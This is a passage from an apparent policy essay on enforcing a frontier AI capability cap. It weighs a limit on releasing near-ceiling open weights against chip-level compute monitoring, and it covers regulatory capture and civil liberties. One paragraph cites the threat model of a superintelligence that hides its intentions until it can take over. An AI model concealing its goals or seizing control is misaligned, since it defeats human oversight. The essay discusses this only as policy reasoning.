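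Gold's warning about regulatory capture still applies to a release limit. Incumbents would help design the tests that decide whether a competitor may publish, and they would profit whenever a rival's model failed. Regulators could reduce this risk by publishing their methods and hiring testers who don't work for any developer, but they would still need technical knowledge held mostly by the companies.

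### Would the fight cost a cap its allies?

danielms supports strong regulation of frontier AI but argues that open weights are the wrong target. The urgent need is to stop frontier development, and that "does not require banning open weight models". danielms supports the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development. On this view, demands to ban open models or data centres are unnecessary and may be counterproductive, presumably because they turn possible allies into opponents. As discussed earlier, danielms also thinks that people outside the frontier laboratories lack the chips to make open models improve themselves.

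Alexander reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly after a small one. Campaigners should therefore use their political influence to push for early action only where waiting for the first warning would be too late. AI takeover is such a case, because a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it could win. Crime with open weights mostly isn't, since governments would act after the first serious hacks or a small biological attack. He admits that biological threats might move too fast for governments to respond in time. But he expects that fighting the supporters of open weights now would fail and use up all the goodwill AI safety advocates have, because those supporters are numerous and sure of their cause.

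This seems right as advice about today's open models. A campaign to ban them would alienate hundreds of companies and the researchers who rely on these models, and would do little to help enforce a capability cap set far above their level.

Alexander's test gives a different answer for near-ceiling weights. A covert project would have good reason to avoid a visible accident, and nobody can recall the weights after the first warning. Waiting for that warning would probably mean acting too late, as it would with a takeover. He also says campaigners may support good policies that incidentally hurt open weights, provided they admit the damage. A capability cap with a release limit would be such a policy.

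danielms's priorities suggest when to raise the issue. Negotiators could agree on the stop first and put the release limit in the same agreement, to take effect only as models approach the ceiling. Supporters of a cap wouldn't need a separate fight over Kimi or GLM. OpenAI's position suggests that the two sides overlap already, since it signed the July letter and also endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. If the stop began near today's frontier, however, the limit would have to apply at once.

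### The alternative is to watch small computers

Without a release limit, governments would have to control how people run near-ceiling models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes building the controls into the chips. A sealed security processor would record large training runs and produce a signed statement of how much computing they used, ideally without revealing the code or data. The most capable models would run only as approved copies on approved chips. Hardware that did not regularly report its compliance would lose some of its capabilities.

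Releasing models that run only on approved hardware would let more people use capable models, but the models would be less open because people could not copy and run them as they like. Chips already in use are a larger difficulty, because most would lack the required processor and would keep working for years. Gomes thinks partial coverage is acceptable during the transition, as it was when countries phased out leaded petrol. Partial coverage worked for petrol because each reduction in pollution helps, but a single project using old chips could break a cap.

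Gomes also warns of a danger to civil liberties, since a government that can monitor and shut down chips could use this power against legitimate research, political opponents or the competitors of a favoured company. Gomes proposes that several parties approve any shutdown, that tamper-evident logs be kept for independent auditors and that the rules expire unless governments renew them. These safeguards are sensible, but governments inclined to abuse the system are the least likely to respect them.

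| | Limit on releasing near-ceiling weights | Monitoring every computer that could run them |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Developers able to train such models, and anyone they give the weights to | Every owner of enough chips, including universities, hospitals and small companies |
| Main cost | Less private use, independent research and control by customers | Less privacy, and a power to stop lawful computing |
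| If the rule proves unnecessary | Developers can publish later | Governments can stop monitoring, but may want to keep the power |
| If someone evades it | Copies can spread permanently | Inspectors may still catch other users |

Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If owners divided them into groups of 16, there would be more than 1.2 million groups, whereas a release limit would apply to perhaps a few dozen developers. Under a release limit, inspectors would still have to look for large hidden clusters, which could train a forbidden model from scratch, but they could leave most small computers alone.

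For models far below the cap, either measure would do more harm than good if a government wants only to enforce the cap. For models near the cap, a release limit is the less intrusive measure, and a government can relax it later if it proves too strict. Most of the harm from a release limit would fall on people who lose access to the weights, so they have a strong claim to guaranteed service, open research and a date by which governments must review the limit.
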